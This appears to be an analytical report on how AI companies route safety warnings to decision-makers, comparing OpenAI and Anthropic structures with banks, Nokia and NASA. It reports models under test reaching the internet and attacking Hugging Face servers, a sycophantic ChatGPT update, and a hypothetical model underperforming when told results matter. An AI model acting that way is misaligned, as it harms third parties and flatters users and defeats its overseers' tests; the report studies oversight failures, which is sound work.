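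OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on whether it and the world were prepared for AI that could match people at most kinds of work. The team's head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, partly because he wanted to publish more freely, and OpenAI moved his staff to other teams. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready.

OpenAI had set up another team, Mission Alignment, a month earlier under Joshua Achiam to keep the company's work in line with its stated aim of benefiting all of humanity. In February 2026 it disbanded this team too and made Achiam chief futurist, a post focused on AI's long-term effects on society. In *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, 吕 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, described the new post as nominal and wrote that Achiam no longer had the power to review products before launch. The article does not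 mention any launch he had reviewed or delayed, so it is hard to tell how much authority he lost. In July, Achiam announced that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no specific reason, and OpenAI had not named a successor at the time.

That same month OpenAI started a team called Strategic Futures under Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. Ball wrote in *That Untravell'd World*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the team reports to the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and works on policy for catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, jobs, and relations between AI companies and governments. It covers both OpenAI's internal governance and proposals for new laws. Kwon welcomed Ball as someone who would "pressure-test and shape our thinking", according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. That sounds like a role challenging leadership's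 thinking, although the team reports to the executive in charge of strategy.

Ball negotiated unusual freedom to write his newsletter, social media posts and forthcoming book without approval from anyone at OpenAI, though he accepts limits on subjects such as lawsuits and confidential product plans. These terms protect his own opinions but not the team's budget, and he did not mention any power over releases.

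The team's main subject also has little to do with next week's release. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) is mainly about how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and influence once advanced AI exists. Ball worries that a state with automated soldiers, officials and tax revenue would no longer need its citizens' cooperation. Safety frameworks largely neglect this kind of risk anticipation, since it starts from a danger that nobody has a test for. But the team is unlikely to notice an odd result in a test log, and even if it did, Kwon's part of the company does not run the tests.

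Superalignment lasted about ten months, Mission Alignment about seventeen, and Achiam's time as chief futurist less than six. If a company closes a forecasting team before its forecasts can be checked, it never learns whether the team forecast well, and the next team has no record to learn from.

The closures alone do not establish that OpenAI treats safety teams worse than other teams. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company had also lost Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems; Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics; and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. But the same article reports a change in the leadership of the revenue organization, and OpenAI had also shut down its video product Sora that year. A fair comparison would require knowing how long its product teams last. No document connects any of the closures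 to a rival, though 吕 cites people in the industry who blame commercial pressure before a planned stock market listing.

### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI's Preparedness team, which is behind the company's tests for catastrophic risks, continued after OpenAI reassigned its first head, Aleksander Madry, in mid-2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng then oversaw the work, SiliconANGLE reported. Weng later left the company, Candela moved to recruiting in 2025, and by December the team had no permanent head. Dylan Scandinaro took over in February 2026, according to *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026), an article on the website of Fame Systems, an IT company.

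Preparedness was the OpenAI team closest to release decisions. It belonged to the Safety Systems organization and tested models for the dangers listed in the Preparedness Framework. The duties in the December 2025 job advertisement for its head included setting risk thresholds and determining when a model needed more safeguards or restrictions. The team therefore saw models before release and could recommend a delay, but could not order one.

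In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. CTech pointed out that this was shortly after OpenAI disclosed that models under test had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The Financial Times said OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams, with different people in charge of biological and cyber risks. Constantin noted that nobody appeared to have lost a job, but that no single team had a view of all the risks any more.

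OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts describe almost the same arrangement. In both, senior people are in charge of separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. In 2025, OpenAI had already described its preparedness work as spread across several teams, so the change in July 2026 may have been smaller than the headlines suggested.

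More depends on whether anyone combines the findings. Suppose a model scores just below the threshold for hacking and just below the threshold for improving AI systems. Each research leader can report that the model passed. But a model with both abilities might break into a data centre and use the computing power to improve itself, which neither test would reveal. Jain is in a position to notice this risk if she has the time and staff to look for it.

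Banks had a similar problem before the 2007–2008 financial crisis. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) quotes Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, describing senior managers who knew about the risky mortgages on their own books but did not realize that their firms were also exposed to the same mortgages through separate investment vehicles, trading partners and complex securities.

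It is less certain who Jain reports to. *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, from the little-known website Intelligibberish, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI put safety under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, in early 2026. If that is still the case, a warning about a biological danger goes from a research leader to Jain and then to Chen, who is also responsible for keeping OpenAI's research ahead of its rivals'.

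### Who can stop a release at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. Removing this power is the first recommendation to OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies.

The Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. OpenAI's board created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member. In September, OpenAI made it an independent committee without him, chaired by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, and gave it the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee stayed with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Delaware's attorney general announced that the committee could halt a release even if the model was within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee has the clearest authority to stop a release of any body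 described here, but its members are part-time directors who depend on others to test the models.

Anthropic gives more authority to a single official. Under the 2025 version of its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough for release. In October 2024, the officer's post passed from one co-founder, Sam McCandlish, to another, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan was also the chief science officer, so he had the same divided responsibilities as Chen. A co-founder who runs research can understand a test result and is hard to ignore, but he is partly judging his own work when his department has built the model.

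Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is outside the company's management. Its trustees own no shares in the company and can choose a growing number of its directors. The trust has continued through changes of membership, including the departure of two of its five original trustees by spring 2024. Most of its power over releases is indirect, because appointing directors is a slow way to stop a release. The main exception is its say over risk reports that rely heavily on a comparison with rivals. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

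In 2026 Anthropic added the Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark, whose new title is Head of Public Benefit. According to Anthropic's announcement, the institute brings together the Frontier Red Team, which looks for the limits of what models can do, and two teams that study AI's effects on society and the economy. It is also starting work on forecasting AI progress. Its stated goal is to tell the world what Anthropic learns about the challenges of powerful AI.

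The institute seems to have better access than Strategic Futures, since its red team works directly with the models. Its head is also a founder, with a route to the other founders who run the company. But the announcement does not mention stop authority, and it describes the institute's influence on Anthropic's decisions only in general terms, saying its findings will inform how the company "chooses to act". Putting the red team in an institute that reports to the public could make its findings harder to suppress. It could also lead the team to favour research that makes good publications over the routine tests executives need before a release.

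### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and what outsiders can check

Google DeepMind has relied on councils of senior staff. One, led by co-founder Shane Legg, dealt with risks from highly capable AI, and another reviewed research and products more generally. The company's 2025 framework listed these councils among the bodies that might review its response to a dangerous capability. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a release independently of the executives, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer.

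Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI product group. Its later frameworks leave the main decisions about dangerous models to senior leaders. At xAI, the institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" and no procedure for deciding whether to release a model that crosses a danger threshold.

The institute's panel of seven experts graded each company on governance and accountability. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades are a limited guide to reporting lines, because three of the four indicators behind them deal with whistleblowing and only one with the company's structure and mandate. Meta, for example, lost credit for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which discourages former employees from speaking out. Whistleblower protection matters most when the normal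 route to leadership has failed, so it is a poor measure of whether that route works.

A separate set of grades covered the safety frameworks, including how they assign responsibility for risk. The companies ranked in the same order, from Anthropic with a B− to xAI with a D, but the gaps were smaller. The panel used public documents and a survey that xAI did not answer, so some of the low marks may reflect a lack of disclosure. The panel's evidence only went up to 3 June 2026, before the dispute over Preparedness and several of the departures from OpenAI.

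Outsiders can check whether a policy exists, who holds a title and often when that person leaves, but they can rarely find out whether a safety officer objected to a release and what happened next. Many entries in the table are therefore incomplete.

| Unit | Reports to | Chooses its own questions | Sees models before release | Stop authority | Outlasted its first head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
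| OpenAI, Superalignment | One co-head was chief scientist | Yes, within its research area | Not public | None known | No |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Not public | Largely | Not public | None known | No |
| OpenAI, Mission Alignment | Not public | Not public | Possibly | Possibly a review before launch | No |
| OpenAI, chief futurist | Not public | Broad remit | Not public | None, according to Yicai | No successor named by July 2026 |
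| OpenAI, Strategic Futures | Chief strategy officer | Yes, within a broad remit | Not public | None announced | Too new |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Head of safety | Mostly set by the framework | Yes | Can only recommend | Yes, but its survival is disputed |
| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee | Board of the OpenAI Foundation | Yes | Through briefings | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic Institute | Led by a co-founder | Yes, within a broad remit | Probably, through its red team | None announced | Too new |
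| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Officer | Not public | Mostly set by the policy | Yes | Shared with the chief executive | Yes |
| Anthropic, Long-Term Benefit Trust | Independent of management | Yes | Through reports | Mostly indirect | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, safety councils | Senior management | Not public | Yes | Unclear | Not public |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Not public | Not public | Not public | None known | Company dispersed it in 2023 |
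| xAI | No substantial team found | – | – | – | – |

The units with the most freedom to choose their questions tend to have the least say over releases. Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Strategic Futures could all study a wide range of questions, while Preparedness and the Responsible Scaling Officer work mainly from a written list of dangers. People who can't stop a release are therefore the most likely to notice a danger that isn't on the list.

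### Inside the product team or outside it

OpenAI has moved safety staff from separate teams into its business units more than once. There is a good case for this, because people inside a product team see a model while it is still changing and know what its developers are trying to achieve. They can often fix a problem before it needs an executive's decision. A separate unit may get the model late, ask for information that nobody has time to provide, and raise objections when changes have become hard to make.

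Rohrbeck and Gemünden similarly found that most "initiators", the companies that relied on foresight for new ideas, had built a formal link between foresight and product development. Volkswagen went further when its American sales were falling, sending 23 managers from departments such as research, marketing and accounting to live around Los Angeles for 18 months. They stayed with customers' families for a few days at a time, and the company then introduced three new models in the United States. The managers learned things in those homes that a remote department would probably have missed.

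The main argument for a separate unit is that testers inside a product team may have divided loyalties. They usually depend on the team's manager for pay and promotion, and that manager wants to release on time. When a competitor causes alarm, the manager can also ask them to work on the product instead of testing it. Staff in a separate unit can also compare findings from several products and study dangers that no current product poses. The weakness of such a unit is that a busy executive can ignore it, and a chief executive can close it without delaying any product.

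A company can decide where its testers work separately from who controls their careers. Suppose a model has ten serious problems. Testers inside the product team notice eight but report only four to the executives, because the others would be awkward for their manager. A separate unit notices five and reports all of them. If the company instead keeps the testers in the product team but lets the head of safety decide their pay and promotion, they may lose some of the developers' trust and notice only seven problems, but report six. These numbers are invented and could easily be different.

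The six-person opponent unit in Rohrbeck and Gemünden's study achieved this combination in the opposite way, with members who belonged to their own unit but attended the projects' meetings. OpenAI's description of Preparedness could also fit, if Jain decides the research leaders' pay and can protect them from reassignment. If their teams' managers decide these things, reporting to Jain may mean little more than sending her documents. Some companies go further and use internal auditors or outside evaluators, whose careers do not depend on the people they examine.

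### Evidence from banks

No study has compared AI companies' reporting lines with the harm their models caused, because there are too few companies and too little data. The closest large-scale evidence comes from banks. Before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, many banks had a chief risk officer who was supposed to restrain traders and executives who earned large bonuses for short-term profits. Some of these officers had much more power than others.

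Ellul and Yerramilli measured this power at 72 large American bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Their index combined six facts, four of them about the risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience and whether the committee met more often than average.

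They compared the index with tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5 percent of trading days, or about 12 days a year. Banks whose index was one standard deviation higher before the crisis (roughly the typical gap between a bank and the average) had 10.6 percent lower tail risk during it. From 1995 to 2010, the same difference in the index was associated with 5.4 to 13.2 percent lower tail risk the next year, depending on the method. Average tail risk was 4.7 percent, so a bank with a stronger risk function would have had tail risk of about 4.1 to 4.4 percent. That reduction is useful but too small to have saved a bank that took reckless risks.

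A cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks, in which case the officer would not be the cause. Ellul and Yerramilli's larger estimate, 13.2 percent, comes from comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in culture. Further tests suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk could not explain the whole result. They still thought that the officer's influence and the bank's appetite for risk both contributed, and that the two were very hard to separate.

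They also found that banks hit hard by the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their risk functions more than other banks afterwards, so a bad experience alone did not make them learn. Outside the crisis years, banks with strong risk functions had no better share returns than the rest, so investors did not seem to value good risk management until a crisis came. An AI company preparing to sell shares can therefore expect little reward from investors for a strong safety team before a crisis.

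Having a chief risk officer did not by itself protect the banks either. In 1994, 40 percent of them had one, and by 2008 all of them did. Ellul and Yerramilli considered the possibility that banks appoint risk officers only to satisfy their supervisors. Their results fit the view that rank, pay and an active committee make a difference, but their index doesn't include the reporting line, so it can't show whether a risk officer should answer to the chief executive.

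*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examined reporting lines, beginning with 372 American banks whose shares lost 38 percent on average between July 2007 and December 2008. Simply having the risk officer on the executive board made no clear difference. Banks with this arrangement did about 2 percentage points worse than the others after adjustment for other characteristics, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Having a separate risk committee did not clearly help either.

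The reporting line did seem to matter. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and profits during the crisis than other banks, while those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse. Aebi and colleagues attributed this to a conflict of interest between the chief executive, who wants growth, and the risk officer, who wants to limit the danger that comes with it.

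This finding rests on very few banks. Detailed information was available for only 85, mostly large ones. Seven had a risk officer who reported to the board of directors, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. With only seven banks in a group, one whose shares do 70 percentage points worse lowers the average by 10 points. The researchers also could not rule out that the seven banks were more careful to begin with. A difference in the officers' rank is unlikely to explain much of the gap, though, because all six who reported to the chief executive sat on the executive board, as did five of the seven who reported to the board of directors.

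Aebi and colleagues also described why a bank might not want a strong risk officer. During the boom, an officer who insisted on caution would have left the bank with lower returns than less careful competitors, and shareholders might have objected. An AI company's head of safety is in a similar position when a rival releases a model first.

The comparison with AI companies is limited in an important way, because both studies measured losses to the banks and their shareholders, not harm to outsiders. A chief executive has less reason to heed a warning about harm to outsiders than one about losses to the firm, which makes a reporting line that bypasses the chief executive more valuable. But an ordinary board also has less reason to heed such a warning. In Aebi and colleagues' data, banks with more independent directors did no better in the crisis and in some comparisons did worse, possibly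 because their boards had pushed them to take risks that shareholders wanted.

A direct line to the board is therefore most likely to help if the board has a duty to someone other than shareholders. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to a nonprofit, and Anthropic's trustees own no shares, so both could be the right people to warn. But OpenAI said in 2024 that its leadership would brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, so the committee would get its information from the executives whose decisions it may have to overrule.

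## How warnings are lost before they reach a decision

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release only if it learns of a reason to do so. For a warning to lead to action, someone has to notice it, believe it and pass it upward, and then a person with authority has to act on it. If each of these four steps succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, only 41 percent of warnings would lead to action. Making one step perfect would raise the figure to 51 percent, so a company that improves only its tests may gain less than it expects.

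### Three filters

Ansoff, who introduced the idea of weak signals, later described three filters that a signal must pass before a firm acts on it. Ilmola and Kuusi (2006) explained these filters in *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* and tried to observe them in practice. The surveillance filter consists of the methods a firm uses to collect and analyse information, and the firm misses anything those methods don't cover. The mentality filter consists of the mental models people use to judge this information, which lead them to discard whatever doesn't fit. The power filter applies when a signal threatens the existing order, because managers who would lose importance if the signal were true tend to ignore or delay it.

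Any of these filters could have stopped the warning from the hypothetical tester who found that a model failed more often when it was told its results mattered. If she had received only the overall pass rate, she would not have seen the difference (the surveillance filter). If she had assumed that all such differences were luck, she would have dismissed it (the mentality filter). Her manager might have left it out of his report because a delay would have hurt his standing (the power filter).

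Supporters of a new technology sometimes get around the last two filters by working on it quietly until its promise is obvious and others quickly join in. A safety researcher can pursue an unpopular concern in the same way, but it may take an accident to make the danger obvious to everyone.

Ilmola and Kuusi studied filtering at an energy company that was looking for new ways to grow in the spring of 2004. They invited 170 managers and senior experts to report changes in the business environment anonymously through a website, and 130 people sent in 342 signals. The researchers then picked out signals that most colleagues had rated as irrelevant but a few had not, and gave them to separate groups to develop. Members of one group wrote scenarios online that covered 8.7 issues on average, and 40 percent of their ideas were radical. Another group met for two workshops and deleted the parts that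 didn't fit. It produced four scenarios, all about production, that covered four issues on average.

Other results were mixed. An open question brought in more signals than a narrow one, but they were hardly more varied. The researchers also expected discussion to produce longer chains of argument, but the online group produced long ones too. The study covered a single company and did not check whether any of the signals mattered later, so it can't show that the online group had better foresight. But it suggests that a meeting can filter out unusual ideas even if nobody sets out to suppress them. If a tester first raises doubts in a release meeting, participants may tone them down to fit the plan.

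Some executives try to compensate for their own filters. Van Veen, Ortt and Badke-Schaub (2019) interviewed 13 top managers of leading Dutch companies for *Compensating for perceptual filters in weak signal assessments*. They found that managers put off judging a weak signal until they had discussed it with people unlike themselves, and that some deliberately looked for signals that did not fit their mental model. The study had no comparison group of less successful managers, who may do the same.

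Van Veen, Ortt and Badke-Schaub used the same interviews in *Mental Models of the Environment Particular to Weak Signal Analysis* (2018), which criticizes earlier studies for rarely checking whether managers perceived the signals as weak at the time. Accounts of accidents have a similar problem, because an observation that looks like a clear warning afterwards may have been one of many oddities before the accident.

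### Two kinds of fear at Nokia

The closest documented link between rivalry and lost warnings comes from the phone maker Nokia. It sold about half of the world's smartphones in 2007 but about a third in 2010, and Microsoft acquired its phone business in 2013. *Distributed Attention and Shared Emotions in the Innovation Process* (Vuori and Huy, 2016) examines the decline through 76 interviews with top managers, middle managers, engineers and outside experts. Vuori and Huy asked people at different levels to describe the same events separately, and compared their answers with internal documents and nearly 1,000 articles and books.

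Nokia's competitive intelligence was very good. Its staff knew about the iPhone roughly a year before the launch and had fairly accurate specifications. A market review identified the lack of touch screens as Nokia's biggest competitive weakness, and the chief executive forwarded it to his subordinates and told them to act. The warning about the iPhone therefore passed all three filters, but the warnings that got lost were about Nokia's own software.

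Nokia's top managers were afraid of competitors and shareholders. One recalled that his hair stood on end when he learned which operating system the iPhone would use. The managers knew that Nokia's system, Symbian, needed a replacement and that building one would take years. But they feared that admitting this publicly would ruin sales and morale, and that they would lose their jobs if they missed quarterly targets. They demanded faster work from middle managers without fully explaining how serious the threat was. One top manager called the pressure they put on the Symbian developers "insane".

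Middle managers mainly feared people inside the company. They described a chairman who shouted at subordinates in front of their colleagues, and an executive who pounded a table so hard that pieces of fruit flew off. Reorganizations sometimes forced people to reapply for their own jobs. Few managers feared Apple, and several thought the iPhone was a bad phone because it lacked 3G, the faster mobile internet connection of the time.

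When top managers demanded a phone by an unrealistic date, a middle manager could agree, or object and risk his position. If he objected, a colleague was usually willing to agree instead. One software leader said that after he declined, his responsibilities shrank. Another manager remembered a supervisor telling staff to move the data points on a chart to make progress look better. Units that knew they would be late kept quiet, hoping another unit would have to admit a delay first.

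Nokia's top managers had little expertise in software and could not easily check what they heard. Their fear also made them prefer people who promised quick results. One of them recalled that phones that came out one or two years late had always been described as one or two months from completion. Improvements that would take six months seemed to mean a long delay for a phone that was nearly ready, so nobody started them. In 2009 Nokia launched the N97 to beat the iPhone, and the phone's poor quality surprised top management.

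Vuori and Huy presented this explanation to 23 people who had been there, and 21 agreed with it. They also sent a summary to 331 managers. Of the 37 who replied, 34 confirmed the main findings. The other 294 may not have replied because they were busy or because they were less convinced.

The study can't prove that fear of rivals caused the silence. The chairman had been chief executive from 1992 to 2006, and his temper was well known before the iPhone existed, so middle managers might have hidden bad news from any boss who wanted a new phone quickly. The interviews took place after Nokia had failed, when many had a reason to blame someone else. Vuori and Huy did not claim fear was the only cause. They studied a single company, chosen as an extreme case, which can't show how common the pattern is. The lost warnings also concerned late and faulty phones, not harm to strangers.

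AI companies differ from Nokia in ways that should help warnings reach decision-makers. Many of Nokia's managers saw no better employer in Finland, but leading AI researchers can and often do move to a competitor, which should make them less afraid of their superiors. The executives who run research at OpenAI and Anthropic also understand the technology better than Nokia's leaders understood software. However, feedback on risk work is slow. Vuori and Huy suggested that people on a flight deck have a strong reason to report problems honestly because mistakes have immediate consequences, while a lie in a business can go undetected for months.

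Vuori and Huy also suggested that Nokia's middle managers might have been more honest if they had feared competitors more and their superiors less, because they would have had a reason to argue about what was feasible. If this hypothesis is right, companies might lose fewer warnings by sharing competitive intelligence with more of their staff. In a later study based on 120 interviews, Vuori and Huy found that Nokia's board helped the company change direction by setting new rules for discussions with top managers and asking for many options instead of one, according to Aalto University. The board also pushed managers to look at data that conflicted with their gut feelings.

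### A deadline at NASA

A deadline can have a similar effect even when there is no rival. On 16 January 2003, shortly after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported on the causes that August.

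Cameras had recorded the strike, and NASA engineers noticed it the next day. They wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The board counted three requests for images. None succeeded, partly because managers paid more attention to whether a request had come through the proper channel than to the reason for it. NASA normally required proof that a flight was safe, but these engineers found that they had to prove it was unsafe, which they could not do without the images. One of them, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email objecting to the decision but never sent it, later explaining that he did not want to jump the chain of command.

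NASA was trying to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had a screen saver that counted down to that date. Accepting that foam could destroy a wing would have meant delaying later flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the schedule had begun to influence managers' decisions, though it did not treat the schedule as the only cause. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, so managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem, which is a clear example of a mentality filter. The board judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been very risky but feasible if NASA had recognized the damage early enough.

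The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and have the sole power to grant exceptions to them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

This design mainly addresses the power filter, since the people judging a danger would lose nothing from a delay. The authority to decide what counts as an anomaly may be as important as the authority over launches. If a project manager can classify a foam strike as routine, nobody with the power to stop the next flight has a reason to look at it. But an independent authority could still share the project team's mistaken beliefs, or fail to hear from an engineer who is reluctant to send an email.

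### Doubts about a ChatGPT update

Before OpenAI released a sycophantic update to ChatGPT in April 2025, testers' doubts reached the people who made the decision, but they may have become vaguer on the way. Three employees told The New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. OpenAI wrote in its own review that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if team members named the problem among themselves but reported only that the model felt off, which would have left the decision-makers comparing a vague impression with precise figures.

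Those figures came from a trial in which some users received the new version, known internally as HH. They preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. OpenAI began tracking such figures in early 2023, which was controversial inside the company at the time. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success.

The trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also used such ratings to judge versions in trials. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in a test that measures approval. The testers' impressions were less precise but more independent of the training.

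OpenAI's surveillance filter had gaps too. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but the release process did not yet include their work. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for signs of psychological distress. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, and OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

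Some staff had raised the broader concern years earlier. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The staff who debated the issue then were discussing other developers' companion apps, so someone would have had to connect their warning to ChatGPT five years later.

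After withdrawing HH, OpenAI went back to a version from March. Altman acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March version, had been too sycophantic. According to the Times, OpenAI kept that version because it did not want to lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding. By then the company knew about the problem, but it described the March version as more balanced than HH and may have thought the remaining flattery was mild enough to fix later.

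In its review, OpenAI promised to formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one because it expected the change to be minor. These steps close several gaps in how OpenAI detects problems, but they do not specify how strong a tester's doubt must be to stop a launch. The same executives could therefore have to choose again between a tester's impression and favourable metrics.

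User metrics explain the April decision best, since OpenAI gave users' positive response as its reason. Uncertainty also contributed, because nobody had measured the fault and the testers could not say exactly what was wrong. The evidence that rivalry influenced the decision is indirect. OpenAI was competing with Google and needed growth to justify its valuation, which may be why return rates mattered so much, but a company without rivals would also want its users to come back. No public document connects the release to a competitor's launch, and the code orange over competitive pressure came six months later.

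### Alerts before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and ran code on 41 of its production servers. According to Fortune (2026), two OpenAI employees told a security conference in August that the attack's origins went back to 7 May, when the company was testing an unreleased model. They traced this date afterwards, so it does not show that anyone knew of a problem at the time.

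The first known warning came in late May, when an internal team noticed that models had found a way to the open internet, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* says the teams involved failed to raise the alarm. A second warning, from a monitoring tool on 27 June, reached on-call staff, who decided that the test did not need to stop. The attack followed at least ten days later.

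OpenAI gave this account in a technical report on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the report showed that the company had missed and failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI wrote more cautiously that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company had reason to be candid, because 15 state attorneys general had demanded more details that month, but it also had reason to present its staff's decisions as understandable.

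The May warning passed the surveillance filter but went no further. The people who noticed it may have thought it was minor, or that someone else was dealing with it. In June, staff who could have stopped the test considered an alert and judged it not serious enough. If they did not know what colleagues had seen in May, the alert would have looked like an isolated event. OpenAI's reported reorganization of its Preparedness team came after the attack, so it can't explain either failure.

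User metrics can't explain the outcome, because the model was not yet on sale and the warnings arose in internal tests. No public evidence shows that staff kept the test running because of a rival. Competition might have made the company more reluctant to pause, but a company with no competitors also dislikes interrupting its tests. Uncertainty is a plausible explanation for what happened in June, when on-call staff had to guess what an alert meant. It is a weaker explanation for what happened in May, when a team had already seen models go where they were not supposed to. An unclear duty to report would explain May better, though that is an inference.

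A decision to continue a test after an alert can also look reasonable but be wrong, because outsiders bear much of the risk. Suppose that stopping a test costs the company 1 unit, and that one alert in fifty comes before an attack that costs the company 30 and its victims 70. Ignoring an alert then costs the company 0.6 on average, so continuing saves it money. With the victims' losses included, the average cost is 2, so the company should stop. Pressure from a rival would make stopping more expensive, but the company makes the wrong choice here even without it.

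OpenAI has since promised to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if the problem remains unresolved, CyberScoop reported. In June, by contrast, someone had to decide to stop the test. The change shifts the burden of proof in the direction that Columbia's engineers needed. OpenAI also ran an automatic review system on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the models' dangerous actions. That is encouraging, but the system's value also depends on how many harmless actions it flags, because staff who receive too many false alarms will learn to dismiss alerts quickly.

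The new rule would have helped most with the June alert, which came from a monitoring tool. In May, people noticed the problem themselves, and an automatic pause can't begin until someone reports it.

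## Organizational designs that led firms to act on unwelcome warnings

An automatic pause like the one OpenAI has promised is one way to make a warning lead to action. Firms in other industries have tried other ways, and some accepted warnings even though acting on them was expensive. To compare these cases, we can ask who raised the warning, how it reached someone with the power to act, what acting cost, and what rivals were doing. The mortgage crisis of 2007 offers the best comparison because similar firms faced the same danger at the same time, and some cut their exposure months before the others.

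### Why some banks acted a year earlier

Before the crisis, large banks and securities firms bought American home loans made to people with weak credit, known as subprime loans, and turned them into securities. They bundled many of these securities into collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. Investors in the bottom layer of a CDO lose money first, and those in the top layer, called super-senior, lose money only after everyone below them has lost everything. Rating agencies considered the top layer extremely safe, and several firms kept large amounts of it.

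In November 2007, financial supervisors from five countries met senior managers at eleven large firms to find out why some had lost far more than others. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) reports their conclusions without naming the firms. By the first half of 2007, senior managers at virtually all the firms were discussing the danger. At some firms, though, staff had taken their concerns to top executives as early as the summer of 2006, which gave those firms up to a year to sell or insure their riskiest holdings while this was still cheap.

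The supervisors attributed part of the difference to how firms valued their holdings. The few that had their own models for valuing super-senior layers before the summer of 2007 generally avoided large surprises. After trading had mostly stopped, some firms made their traders sell part of a holding to see what price it would fetch. This resembles the probing step in corporate foresight, since the firm spends a little to get evidence instead of arguing about a forecast. Firms that did badly kept valuing the super-senior layers at or near full price while the underlying loans were visibly deteriorating. They relied on the rating agencies, although they had skilled credit analysts elsewhere in the business.

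Firms also differed in how they shared information internally. In some, the hierarchy delayed or distorted bad news on its way up, while others removed layers of management from the reporting line as the crisis developed. Some managers knew that lenders were lowering their standards, but colleagues elsewhere in the same firm did not and kept buying. Several of the more successful firms asked their consumer-lending staff about default rates and used the answers to limit their CDO business.

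The supervisors' observations suggest that independent risk staff are not enough. The supervisors did not hear of a problem with independence at any of the firms, including those that lost heavily. In the firms that avoided large losses, risk staff also had authority and dealt directly with senior business managers. This fits the statistical studies of bank risk officers, which found that having such an officer did not by itself protect a bank.

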